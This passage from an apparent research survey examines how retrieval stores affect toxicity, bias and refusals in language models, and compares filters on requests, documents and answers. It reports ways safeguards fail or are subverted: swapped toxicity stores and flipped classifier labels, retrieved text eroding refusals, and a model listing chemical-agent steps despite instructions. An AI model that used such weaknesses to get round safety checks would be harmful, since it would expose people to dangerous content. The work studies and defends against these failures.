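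Developers can also use the toxic store to respond to new kinds of abuse without training. The researchers added five sets of toxic comments, one after another, about politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians. Each set had about 1,300 to 2,400 comments. They then used other toxic comments on the same subjects as prompts. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on these prompts was 0.63 without any stores, and 0.40 once Goodtriever had all five sets. DExperts did slightly better, at 0.37, when the researchers retrained it on all the data at each step, but worse, at 0.46, when they trained it only on each new set in turn.

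Automatic labels seemed to work even better than human ones. Expected maximum toxicity fell to 0.18 with much smaller stores that Perspective API had labelled. But Perspective API also scored the results, so the stores may have captured what it scores as toxic rather than what a human reader would consider toxic.

Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the method by swapping the roles of the two stores. In the example, this would raise the probability of "idiot" from 50% to 97%. The stores would contain the same comments as before, so someone checking their contents would find nothing wrong. This qualifies the 2022 claim that a database of harmful items makes a model toxic, because the effect depends on how the system uses the database.

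### Class-RAG's library of unsafe requests

Safety classifiers can use harmful examples in a similar way. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier from Meta that judges whether a user's prompt is safe. It uses a library of about 7,000 example prompts, half safe and half unsafe, each with a label and a short explanation. For every new prompt, the retriever fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A version of the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained for this task, reads all four and answers "safe" or "unsafe".

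To moderate a new kind of harm, the operator adds examples to the library. Chen and colleagues say this takes minutes to hours, while retraining a classifier takes days or weeks. They tested this method on I2P++, a collection that mixes unsafe prompts for image generators with harmless photo captions. With the original library, the area under the classifier's precision-recall curve, which is 1 if it ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one, was 0.229. It rose to 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples, some from I2P++ and some from another collection, without changing the classifier's weights.

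The new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so this was a favourable case. A new form of abuse would rarely come with hundreds of labelled examples. Averaged over plain prompts and prompts disguised with typing errors, inserted punctuation and similar tricks, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with just the first 212 examples, and to 0.677 with all 1,691. With no library, the average was 0.303, so the original library had made the classifier slightly worse on this collection.

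Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict on 99.5% of safe prompts but only 12.3% of unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to knowledge of unsafe content that Llama 3's own safety training had left in its weights. Someone who tampered with the labels could therefore block almost every harmless request but get only about one in eight harmful ones approved.

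Goodtriever and Class-RAG both need to keep harmful text in their stores and have it identified as harmful. An operator who runs one filter over every collection in a product would damage these defences. It is safer to keep such examples in a separate store, labelled by purpose, that the generator cannot use as ordinary source material.

### Tests on newer models

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) measured toxicity with newer models, including GPT-4o. They started from sentences in which speakers describe themselves, for example as a Catholic grandmother, and had a small language model expand these into dialogues. They counted a dialogue as fair if Perspective API scored it below 0.1 and as unfair if it scored above 0.5. They built six stores in which the share of unfair dialogues ranged from none to all.

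In this task and two others, most models gave less fair output as the share of unfair items in the store rose, and 20% was enough to produce biased responses. The most effective remedy tested was to have another language model summarise the retrieved dialogues before the generator read them, leaving the store unchanged. This reduced toxicity more than switching retrievers or re-ranking the results. In some tests, retrieval made a model less fair even when the store contained no unfair items.

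The closest tests from 2025 change the store but measure social bias instead of toxicity. For *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) collected about 64,000 sentences in pairs. One sentence in each pair repeats a stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", and the other reverses it, in this case by saying the same about men. They asked 16 models questions whose correct answer was "unknown", because the text gave no way to tell, for instance, whether the man or the woman was the secretary. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of reversed ones, so zero is best. These are the gender scores for three of the models.

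| Model | No store | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Reversed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

A perfect filter that deleted every stereotype from a mixed store would change the scores from those in the fourth column to those in the last, which are lower for 15 of the 16 models. This supports store filtering more strongly than the RETRO test did, probably because these models read the retrieved sentences as part of their input and the questions gave them little other information. When the question text contained the answer, the choice of store mattered much less.

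The same test shows how such a filter can overshoot. The deletion leaves only reversed stereotypes in the store. A Mistral model scored 0.7 with the mixed store and −10.5 with the reversed sentences, so the filter would have taken the model from almost no measured bias to a strong bias in the other direction.

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) describes a finer test that varied the ratio of opposing documents step by step in small stores, the smallest with 352 documents. With two of three retrievers, the bias in the answers of a Llama model with 405 billion weights rose linearly with the bias in the store. This relationship did not hold for the third retriever, whose embedding model was badly skewed. Deleting some of the biased material can therefore reduce bias in the answers proportionately, but only if the retriever selects fairly from what remains.

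Zhang and colleagues list toxicity among the harms that still need testing in retrieval systems. Repeating the RETRO experiment on a current model will soon require a different way to score the output, because Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines this loss for toxicity research. Perspective's scores had already drifted downwards over the years, so Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of older methods before comparing those methods with their own. Nobody can rescore output with Perspective after it closes, so a new study will have to run the old models again or score their saved output with another classifier.

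## Safe documents, unsafe answers

Unlike the models in the RETRO and Goodtriever tests, chat models have learned to refuse harmful requests. A retrieved passage can supply them with harmful content, and it can also make them less likely to refuse. If harmless passages weaken refusal too, removing the harmful ones won't fully prevent unsafe answers.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024, including Meta's Llama-3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, both without retrieval and with five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for each question. The store held 20.5 million paragraphs, none of them planted. The retriever used BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more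 weight. Automatic judges labelled both the answers and the sets of retrieved paragraphs as safe or unsafe.

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without retrieval and to 9.2% (more than 500) with it. The models were generally less safe with retrieval, although those that were safest without it also tended to be safest with it.

Harmful paragraphs cannot account for most of this rise, because the retriever returned them for few questions. The judge rated 94.7% of the retrieved sets as safe. Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with those sets, about 26 times its rate without retrieval, and to 31.5% of those with the other sets.

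### What a perfect filter would remove

These figures allow an estimate of what store filtering could achieve. The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of set occurs:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

If a perfect filter removed every unsafe paragraph, and the questions that had retrieved them then led to unsafe answers as often as the other questions, the overall rate of unsafe answers would fall to 7.9%. The same calculation works for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

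| Model | Unsafe answers with safe sets | Unsafe answers with unsafe sets | All questions | All questions after a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The last column is an estimate, as nobody filtered the store and asked the questions again. In general, a perfect filter lowers the rate of unsafe answers by

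s · (u − c)

where s is the share of requests that retrieve unsafe material, u is the rate of unsafe answers to those requests, and c is the rate once the material has gone. For Llama-3-8B this is 0.053 × (31.5 − 7.9), or about 1.3 percentage points. That would remove one in seven of its unsafe answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lose nearly a third of its unsafe answers but only 0.3 points, because it gave so few to begin with. Its figure of 6.8% also rests on only about 20 unsafe answers.

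The estimate assumes that c equals the rate for questions that retrieved safe sets. This may be wrong, because questions that retrieve unsafe paragraphs may be more dangerous, or Wikipedia may cover their subjects in more detail. But even if the filter prevented every unsafe answer to those questions, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers would still be 7.5%, all from questions whose paragraphs the judge rated safe. Cleaning the store could therefore undo at most 1.7 points of the 8.9-point rise.

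### How a harmless passage leads to a harmful answer

An and colleagues observed models giving unsafe answers from safe paragraphs in two ways. In one, the model puts harmless facts to harmful use. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone asks how to smuggle goods across a border and the retriever finds an article on how customs officers search lorries. Most readers would have good reasons to consult the article, but the model can turn it into advice on where officers seldom look. A filter that checks the article without the question has no basis for removing it.

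The model can also add harmful details from its weights that none of the retrieved paragraphs contain, so deleting paragraphs cannot remove them. A chat model would normally withhold these details, but retrieval somehow causes it to include them.

An and colleagues suspect that harmless paragraphs on a dangerous subject prompt the model to recall unsafe information from its training. Their comparison of safe and unsafe document sets uses different questions for each, and it can't show what weakens the refusal. The cause might be the subject of the paragraphs, the amount of extra text, or the new task of answering from documents.

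Hu and colleagues, who studied fairness, offer a different explanation for a similar effect. They found extra bias even with a clean store, and they attribute it to confidence. Retrieved text made the models more willing to give a definite answer to a loaded question and less likely to say they did not know. Partial cleaning could also fail against the biases it targeted. When the researchers removed examples of well-known biases, such as those about race and gender, unfair examples about other groups still made the answers on race and gender less fair.

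### One document is enough

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) connected five models to software that let each model decide whether to search Wikipedia and what to search for. They then measured how often the models refused harmful requests, using 200 prompts from XSTest and 250 tasks from SafeArena.

| Model | XSTest, no retrieval | XSTest, Wikipedia | SafeArena, no retrieval | SafeArena, Wikipedia |
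|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 90% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 82% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 88% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% | 81% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 75% | 68% |

All five models refused less often on both collections and with open web search. The additional answers were not necessarily all harmful. An automatic judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is harmless. On XSTest, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 with Wikipedia, although it refused 12 percentage points fewer requests. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell further, from 4.91 to 4.27.

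Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, refused 99% of the XSTest prompts without retrieval and 68% with it. The model with 27 billion weights refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, the drop was 58 points for the smaller model and 21 points for the larger one, which is still large. Yu and colleagues stress that the gap remains at every size, but it also narrows in their results, so results from small models probably overstate the effect in large ones.

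The effect also occurred with a more modern retriever, based on embeddings, which lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate to 68% on XSTest and 36% on SafeArena. The researchers also tested a version of the model that other developers had altered to stop it refusing, by removing the internal signal that leads to refusal. Without retrieval, that version refused 78% of requests on XSTest and 54% on SafeArena. By this measure, retrieving encyclopaedia articles weakened refusal more than a deliberate attempt to remove it.

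Most of the drop in refusals came with the first document. Letting the model search four times, with ten documents each time, lowered the refusal rate only slightly further. The model was no less safe, and often slightly safer, when the researchers improved its search terms so that it found the right documents about three times as often. An operator who removes some documents from a store, or passes on fewer per request, is therefore unlikely to restore refusals unless the model sometimes receives no documents.

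From this, Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. They suggest that the text may lead the model to treat its job as summarising information instead of judging the request, or that the instruction to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. The experiment cannot separate either effect from that of the documents' content, because the models with retrieval ran in different software, with different instructions, from the models without it. To find out whether the content matters, researchers have to give a model the same question and instructions with different documents.

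### The same question with different documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser did this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (September 2026). They chose the documents themselves instead of using a retriever, so a model could not look safe just because a poor search missed the dangerous article. Each question appears in four conditions.

1. The model receives no documents and has to answer from its own knowledge.
2. It receives one Wikipedia article that contains the answer.
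3. It receives articles, usually three, on the same subject but without the answer. For a question about a bomb, one of these was about blast walls.
4. It receives articles, again usually three, on unrelated and harmless subjects such as birds or arboretums.

In the last three conditions, the instructions tell the model to use only the documents.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on subjects such as explosives, fraud and suicide, and propose harmful questions that each article would answer. This produced 987 questions, nearly a third of them about explosives. They tested with a more balanced selection of 346. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the documents and found that the articles chosen to contain the answer gave it fully for 58% of the questions and partly for the rest, and that the related articles never did.

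Five models with publicly available weights answered every question in every condition. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each response conveyed the specific harmful information requested. The table gives the percentage of responses that did.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
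| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The researchers measured the rates of unsafe answers separately, using three safety classifiers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. These rates were lower than the rates above, partly because the classifiers passed answers that described historical events and answers that began with a statement of educational purpose before going into detail.

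For every model, both measures were highest when the documents contained the answer. Unsafe answers increased most for technical subjects, such as explosives, chemical and radiological weapons, drugs and cyberattacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that the models may lack the necessary details in their weights and so depend on the document. If so, filtering the store could help most with these subjects.

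Related articles had a much weaker effect. The rate of unsafe answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly what it was without documents, or fell below it. Phi's rate was slightly higher but still very low, and only Qwen's was clearly higher. Without documents, Qwen refused in one case to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. Given related articles, it wrote that they did not contain the details, then listed the steps to consider anyway. This is the second route that An and colleagues described, and it happened despite an instruction to use only the documents.

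Unrelated articles led to the safest answers from all five models, which counts against the view that any retrieved text weakens refusal. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) provides similar evidence for web pages. A page on the subject of the request cut the probability that Qwen-2.5-7B would begin with a refusal from 0.83 to 0.18, while an unrelated page lowered it only to 0.77. The test used 50 requests selected because they showed the effect, so the size of the drop is not typical, but the difference between the two pages is still informative.

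Models given unrelated documents responded safely partly because they were instructed to use only the documents. Many of their refusals stated only that the documents did not contain the answer. When asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents, Phi refused on safety grounds if it had no documents, but when given articles on gardening, it replied that the documents were about gardening. Both replies are harmless, but the second kind of refusal would fail once someone supplied a document with the answer. Without the instruction, a model might also answer from what it learned in training. Comparing this condition with the no-document condition therefore mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the instruction, and may hide some harm that extra text would cause by itself.

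Length could also matter more in longer inputs. The articles in this test totaled at most 36,000 characters per question, or very roughly 9,000 tokens. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), researchers padded the input of xAI's Grok 4 Fast with random text, to 100,000 tokens and beyond. The model's refusals changed unevenly, depending on the kind of harm. Few retrieval systems pass on that much text for a simple question, but a system that searches many times might.

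### Why the two studies point in different directions for filtering

The 2025 study suggests that a perfect filter would hardly help, but the 2026 study suggests it would help a great deal. If a filter removed the article with the answer and related articles took its place, the share of responses that conveyed the harmful information would fall from 41.3% to 4.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 17.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For all five models, filtering would bring the share to within about two percentage points of its level without documents, or below it.

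Much of the disagreement comes from s, the share of requests that retrieve unsafe material. In An and colleagues' test it was 5.3%, because they started with the questions and Wikipedia contained little unsafe text to retrieve for them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* it is 100%, because the researchers started with articles that contained dangerous details and wrote a question for each. A real store falls between these values, depending on what it contains and what people ask. For example, questions about explosives may often retrieve unsafe text from a chemistry archive but will rarely do so from a company's holiday policy.

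The studies also use "safe" in different senses. An and colleagues' judge labelled the retrieved text as safe or unsafe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked whether a document answers a particular harmful question. An encyclopaedia article on the history of a bomb can be labelled safe and still answer such a question. Some of the sets the judge rated safe in 2025 may therefore have contained the answer, which would explain part of the 7.9% without any change in how readily the model recalls dangerous knowledge. Nobody has reanalysed the earlier data to measure that part.

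The second sense is the useful one for an operator, but it is harder to filter for. An operator who filters the store before anyone asks a question would have to foresee every harmful use of every article. Strict filtering of this kind on Wikipedia would delete much of its coverage of weapons, drugs and crime, including material that historians, doctors and students need.

### How far to trust the judges

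All these results depend on automatic judges. An and colleagues report 85% agreement for theirs, which seems too low to measure a rate of 0.3%, but the judge probably made few mistakes on the answers without retrieval because plain refusals are easy to recognise. Retrieval leads to longer and more mixed answers, which are harder to classify, so the 9.2% figure is less certain than the 0.3% figure. Judging error alone is unlikely to explain a jump of this size, but it could explain the smaller differences between models.

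Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their three classifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two classifiers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Llama Guard and WildGuard reached 0.66, while the other two pairs reached only 0.47 and 0.48. The classifiers differed most on particular subjects. For example, ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of answers about financial crime, while WildGuard flagged 23%. The pattern across the four conditions was still broadly similar with all three classifiers.

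Retrieved text can also affect the models that judge whether answers are safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that safety classifiers changed their verdict on 8.4% of answers when they also read retrieved documents. In a sample of 150 such changes, 64% were cases in which the classifier missed harm it had caught without the documents. A study that gives the judge the documents along with the answer is therefore likely to undercount the harm that retrieval causes.

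### Other stores and newer models

An and colleagues' test and *RAG-Safety-Bench* both used only documents from Wikipedia, so their results may differ for other material. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) reports a milder version of the effect for questions about mental health. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, a model that retrieved documents for every question failed more often than it did without retrieval, for example by making unfounded assumptions about the person asking. When it retrieved documents for only 7.5% of those questions, its failure rate was the same as without retrieval.

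Harmful documents can also make a model refuse too much. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) mixed harmful text into the documents that accompanied harmless medical, chemical and general questions. The models refused some questions they should have answered, depending on how much harmful text there was, how it was arranged and how developers had trained the model. Removing harmful documents could therefore make a system more useful as well as safer, but counting only unsafe answers would miss the gain in usefulness.

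Harmless documents make newer models less safe less consistently than An and colleagues' results suggest. *RAG-Safety-Bench* tested five models released in 2024 and 2025, and only Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the older ones, became clearly less safe when given related articles that did not contain the answer. Ministral-3-8B, the newest, did not, but when the article contained the harmful information, it conveyed that information in 91% of cases, more than any other model. Its newer training had therefore not taught it to refuse to repeat harmful information from a document. Skill at using documents does not explain which models refused, either. All five answered more than 80% of ordinary questions correctly when given the right document, and the models that answered the most correctly tended to give away less harmful information, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

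The five models are also small (7 to 14 billion weights), and the researchers ran each question only once. They left out commercial models because asking the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, and they invite people with internal access to those models to run the benchmark and publish the results.

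## Filtering prompts, documents or answers

A harmless document can lead to a harmful answer, so an operator may do better to filter something other than the store. In one case An and colleagues describe, the retriever found a document about police using GPS trackers to monitor vehicles, and the model turned it into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit.

A filter on the store would find only a description of ordinary police work, and deleting the document would also take it away from law students and journalists. A filter on the prompt can detect that the user wants to escape from the police, but it runs before the search, so it cannot check what the model will find. A filter on the answer can check the finished advice, whether it came from the document or from the model's weights. By then the operator has already used computation on the search and the answer, and the check adds more computation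 to every answer.

Some requests are difficult for all three kinds of filter. Someone who has left a violent partner might ask how to check her car for a tracker. A suspect might ask the same thing, the same document would be relevant, and a good answer would help both.

### A test with one web page per request

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* compares defences at several of these points, using 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. For each request, the researchers collected up to five real web pages on the same subject, 1,405 in total. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act, for example with safety warnings) to 5 (directly provides what was requested). Eight models with publicly available weights, each with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then answered the requests under four conditions.

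| Condition | What the model receives | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The text of a page, pasted in before the request | 2.47 |
| Agent | The request and a web address, which the model opens with a tool before answering | 2.66 |
| DEFER | An instruction to open the address, and the harmful request only in the next message | 2.44 |

GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (a full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a harmful request as successful if the answer scored 3 or more. This threshold is low, since an answer can score 3 for engaging with the request without any warning, even if it contains nothing glaringly inappropriate. A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, which the models often supplied without retrieval.

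The prompt gave the agents the address of each page, much as a user might paste a link into a chat, so they did not search for it. In a separate test, the researchers left out the address and let each model decide whether to open a page. Qwen2.5-3B tried to open one for 85% of the harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and o4-mini for 1%. Agents that search for themselves may therefore encounter the problem much less often than the main test suggests.

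### Seven defences on the same requests

Without any defence, the agents gave harmful answers to 46.4% of requests, compared with 24.6% for the same models without retrieval. The table shows how much each defence lowered the agents' rate.

| Defence | What it checks or changes | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Checks the request | 46% | At most 3% (estimate) |
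| Joint filter | Checks the request and the page together | 46% | At most 14% (estimate) |
| Page filter | Checks the page before the model opens it | 46% | About 41% (estimate) |
| Summary | Replaces the page with a summary of 400 words | 47% | 39% |
| Best passages | Replaces the page with the five passages closest to the request | 47% | 45% |
| DEFER | Opens the page before the request arrives | 46% | 38% |
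| Output filter | Checks the finished answer | 46% | 5% |

All four filters used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights. The tests of summaries and passages used only six of the eight models, so their starting rate was slightly different.

The first three results are estimates because the researchers measured only what these filters flagged and did not generate new answers. In a sample of 577 request-page pairs, the request filter flagged 97.1% of the requests, so at most 2.9% could have led to a harmful answer. The joint filter flagged 86.1% of the pairs.

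The page filter flagged 25.5% of the pages. If withholding a flagged page brought the rate for that request down to the level without retrieval, the overall rate would fall by

0.255 × (46.4 − 24.6) = 5.6 percentage points

The real reduction could be larger, because the flagged pages may have led to more harmful answers than the average page.

### Checking the request

The request filter did best in this comparison largely because every request was openly harmful. It also flagged none of 488 ordinary trivia questions, but few filters would flag those. The test included nothing like the woman's question about her car, so it doesn't show how many legitimate questions on sensitive subjects the filter would block.

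*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* provides evidence that a request filter does not work better when it can also read the documents. It tested five safety classifiers on 6,795 harmful prompts, presented first alone and then together with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The classifiers changed their verdict on 10.9% of the prompts, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

The classifiers changed about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 harmless prompts, most of which were chosen because they look dangerous. Two thirds of these changes were corrections. Harmless documents therefore seem to make the classifiers more lenient towards any prompt. Instructions to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes for three of the five classifiers, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

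The joint filter in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* had the same weakness. Llama Guard still flagged 99.6% of the requests it had flagged on their own when the researchers added a page it classified as unsafe, but only 78.2% when they added one it classified as safe. An operator who wants to check both requests and pages is better off running two separate filters than one that reads them together.

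The joint filter also flagged some legitimate uses. When the request was only to summarise the page, it flagged 27% of the pages that opposed the harmful act. A teacher preparing a lesson on fraud prevention could run into such a false positive.

### Adding safety instructions

An operator can also instruct the model to be more careful, which takes almost no extra resources. Yu and colleagues gave their agents two such instructions. Before each search, an agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns, then either adjust its query or explain why it could not proceed. After writing an answer, it had to check the answer for accuracy, relevance and ethics and revise it if necessary.

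The table gives the averages for the five models that refused less often when they could search Wikipedia. The harm and bias scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

| Measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, XSTest | 97% | 80% | 85% |
| Refusals, SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 72% |
| Harm score, XSTest | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.64 |
| Harm score, SafeArena | 4.54 | 3.96 | 4.30 |
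| Bias score, BBQ | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.40 |
| Bias score, AIR-Bench | 3.85 | 3.06 | 3.31 |

The instructions recovered between a fifth and three fifths of the safety lost through retrieval, depending on the measure. They worked well for Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate on XSTest rose from 86% to 97%, almost the rate without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 85% to 76%, but its answers became slightly less harmful, so it apparently replaced some refusals with harmless answers.

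The drop in the bias scores probably overstates the damage. When asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, the model using Wikipedia emphasised female victims. Yu and colleagues use this answer as an example of bias, although they acknowledge that statistics support it.

They suspect that the safety instructions fell short because the agent's main instructions, to search and then answer, outweighed them. The wording of the safety instructions may also have contributed, because it allowed the model to rewrite a harmful query as a neutral one instead of refusing. A neutral query tends to return harmless documents on the same subject, and even those can weaken refusals.

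Limiting the agent to one document or improving its search terms did not restore the baseline either. On 250 harmless prompts, answers scored 4.39 without retrieval and 4.45 with web search, a difference that could be due to chance. Retrieval therefore seems to cause problems when requests are harmful, and a good request filter could stop many such requests before the search begins.

### Filtering or rewriting the documents

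The page filter in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* flagged only 39% of the pages that directly provided what the harmful request asked for, so an operator using it on a store would keep most of them. It also wrongly flagged 19% of the pages that opposed the harmful act, and the operator would lose those.

Even a perfect filter that kept only pages opposing the harmful act would have left slightly more than half of the increase in harm scores that came with retrieval. The agents' average harm score was 1.80 without retrieval, 2.66 across all pages, and 2.25 when the researchers looked only at the opposing pages. Those pages may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as length or source, so stance alone may not explain the whole difference.

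The average score fell to 1.72 when the pages were unrelated to the request. A filter so strict that it left only unrelated pages would make the agent about as safe and about as useful as a model without retrieval.

The researchers also had GPT-4o replace terms from the harmful subject in opposing pages with neutral ones, then repeated their test of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals with the same selected requests. The probability that the model would begin with a refusal rose from 0.18 to 0.65, most of the way back to its level when no page was supplied. Rewriting pages could be less drastic than deleting them, but the law student would get little help from a page on GPS trackers that no longer mentions trackers.

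Summaries kept more of the useful content but improved safety less. Hu and colleagues found them the best remedy for toxic dialogues, where a summary can leave out the abusive wording. Here, the problem seemed to be the subject itself, which a faithful summary keeps. With them, only Llama-3.1-8B returned to the rate it had without retrieval. Selecting the best passages helped even less on average, probably because the retriever chose those most relevant to the harmful request.

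A document filter has less to correct with large commercial models. With copyright requests excluded, opposing pages raised the average harm score by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models.

A store filter does save work in a fixed collection, because the operator checks each document only once, however many people later ask about it. The operator loses this advantage when an agent searches the open web, because the operator does not have the pages in advance, unless a list of approved sites limits where the agent can look.

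### Checking the answer

The output filter read the harmful request together with the finished answer, and the researchers counted every flagged answer as replaced by a refusal.

| Condition | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| Inline | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Agent | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| DEFER | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

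For every 1,000 of these harmful requests, the filter would reduce the number of harmful answers from about 246 to 36 for models without retrieval, and from about 464 to 51 for agents. The filter stopped a slightly larger share of the agents' harmful answers (89% compared with 85%), but more still got through because agents gave more of them to begin with.

The researchers emphasise the remaining gap of 1.5 percentage points between agents and models without retrieval. An operator may care more that the filtered agents gave harmful answers to 5.1% of requests, while the unfiltered models without retrieval did so for 24.6%. The output filter therefore prevented far more harmful answers than retrieval had added.

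The false positive rates are harder to interpret because *Relevance as a Vulnerability* does not define them. They are probably the share of harmless answers that the filter blocked. If so, without retrieval the filter replaced 7–9% of harmless answers with a refusal, and with an agent it replaced 21–25%. An example of a harmless answer would be an explanation of the dangers and legal consequences of evading the police, given to a user who asked for help doing so. The rate may be higher for agents because they more often discuss the subject before declining to help, which makes a harmless answer look more like a harmful one.

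Every request in the test was harmful, so these rates do not mean that the filter would block a fifth of ordinary questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The second stage uses a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The filter refused 0.05% of production traffic, or about one request in 2,000. It needed only about a fortieth of the computing overhead of a single classifier that checks each exchange, so checking every answer need not take much computing.

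Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend filters at several points, from the store to the output. Going by the results above, if a request filter missed 2.9% of harmful requests, and 5.1% of those led to a harmful answer that passed the output filter, only about 0.15% of harmful requests would end in a harmful answer. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but filters that use the same classifier, as these did, would probably miss many of the same cases.

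### Changing how the agent works

DEFER needs no classifier. It has the model open the page first, on a harmless instruction, because the researchers suggest that a model which has already opened a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse afterwards. This lowered the average harm score for seven of the eight models. It also raised average accuracy from 69% to 85% on 94 trivia questions with the right Wikipedia page supplied.

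The results for commercial models were mixed. With pages that opposed the harmful act, DEFER reduced successful requests from 11.7% to 4.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but increased them from 23.1% to 32.7% for DeepSeek-V3. The method also works only if the page is chosen before the system processes the request. This is possible when a user has already selected a document, but a search agent has to process the request first to determine what to look for.

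Developers can also train the agent to search more safely. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that search agents gave up to twice as many harmful answers as the same models without search, and up to three times as many after training that rewarded only correct answers. They then trained the agent on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests. For the harmful requests, the agent lost points for unsafe answers and gained points for safe ones, with more points for more helpful answers. It also gained or lost points for each search query, depending on whether a judge model rated it safe.

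This reduced harmful answers from a model with 7 billion weights by more than 90% across three collections of harmful requests. The agent answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only for accuracy. Zhan and colleagues removed nothing from the store, but they had to retrain the model, which store filtering was supposed to avoid.

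## Filtering training data instead

Zhan and colleagues changed their search agent's behaviour by retraining it, but did not try to remove what it knew. Developers can also remove harmful items from the data before training, so that the model never learns from them. In 2022, Blattmann and colleagues suggested that editing a database could be cheaper than filtering training data in this way. Two controlled experiments, one on pictures and one on text, have since measured what such filtering achieves, and they provide most of the figures needed to compare costs.

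### One image generator trained on seven datasets

Existing image generators differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of their training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the same generator on seven datasets. The team came from the German research centre DFKI, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the company Black Forest Labs. Their generator has 1.2 billion weights and doesn't retrieve from a database. A ready-made text encoder, left unchanged, converts each prompt into vectors for the generator.

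The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned pictures made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. They then removed the flagged pictures, duplicated them or drew smaller samples, and kept the rest of the training procedure the same.

Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit violence, nudity, self-harm and other unsafe content. The table shows how many of them LlavaGuard rated unsafe.

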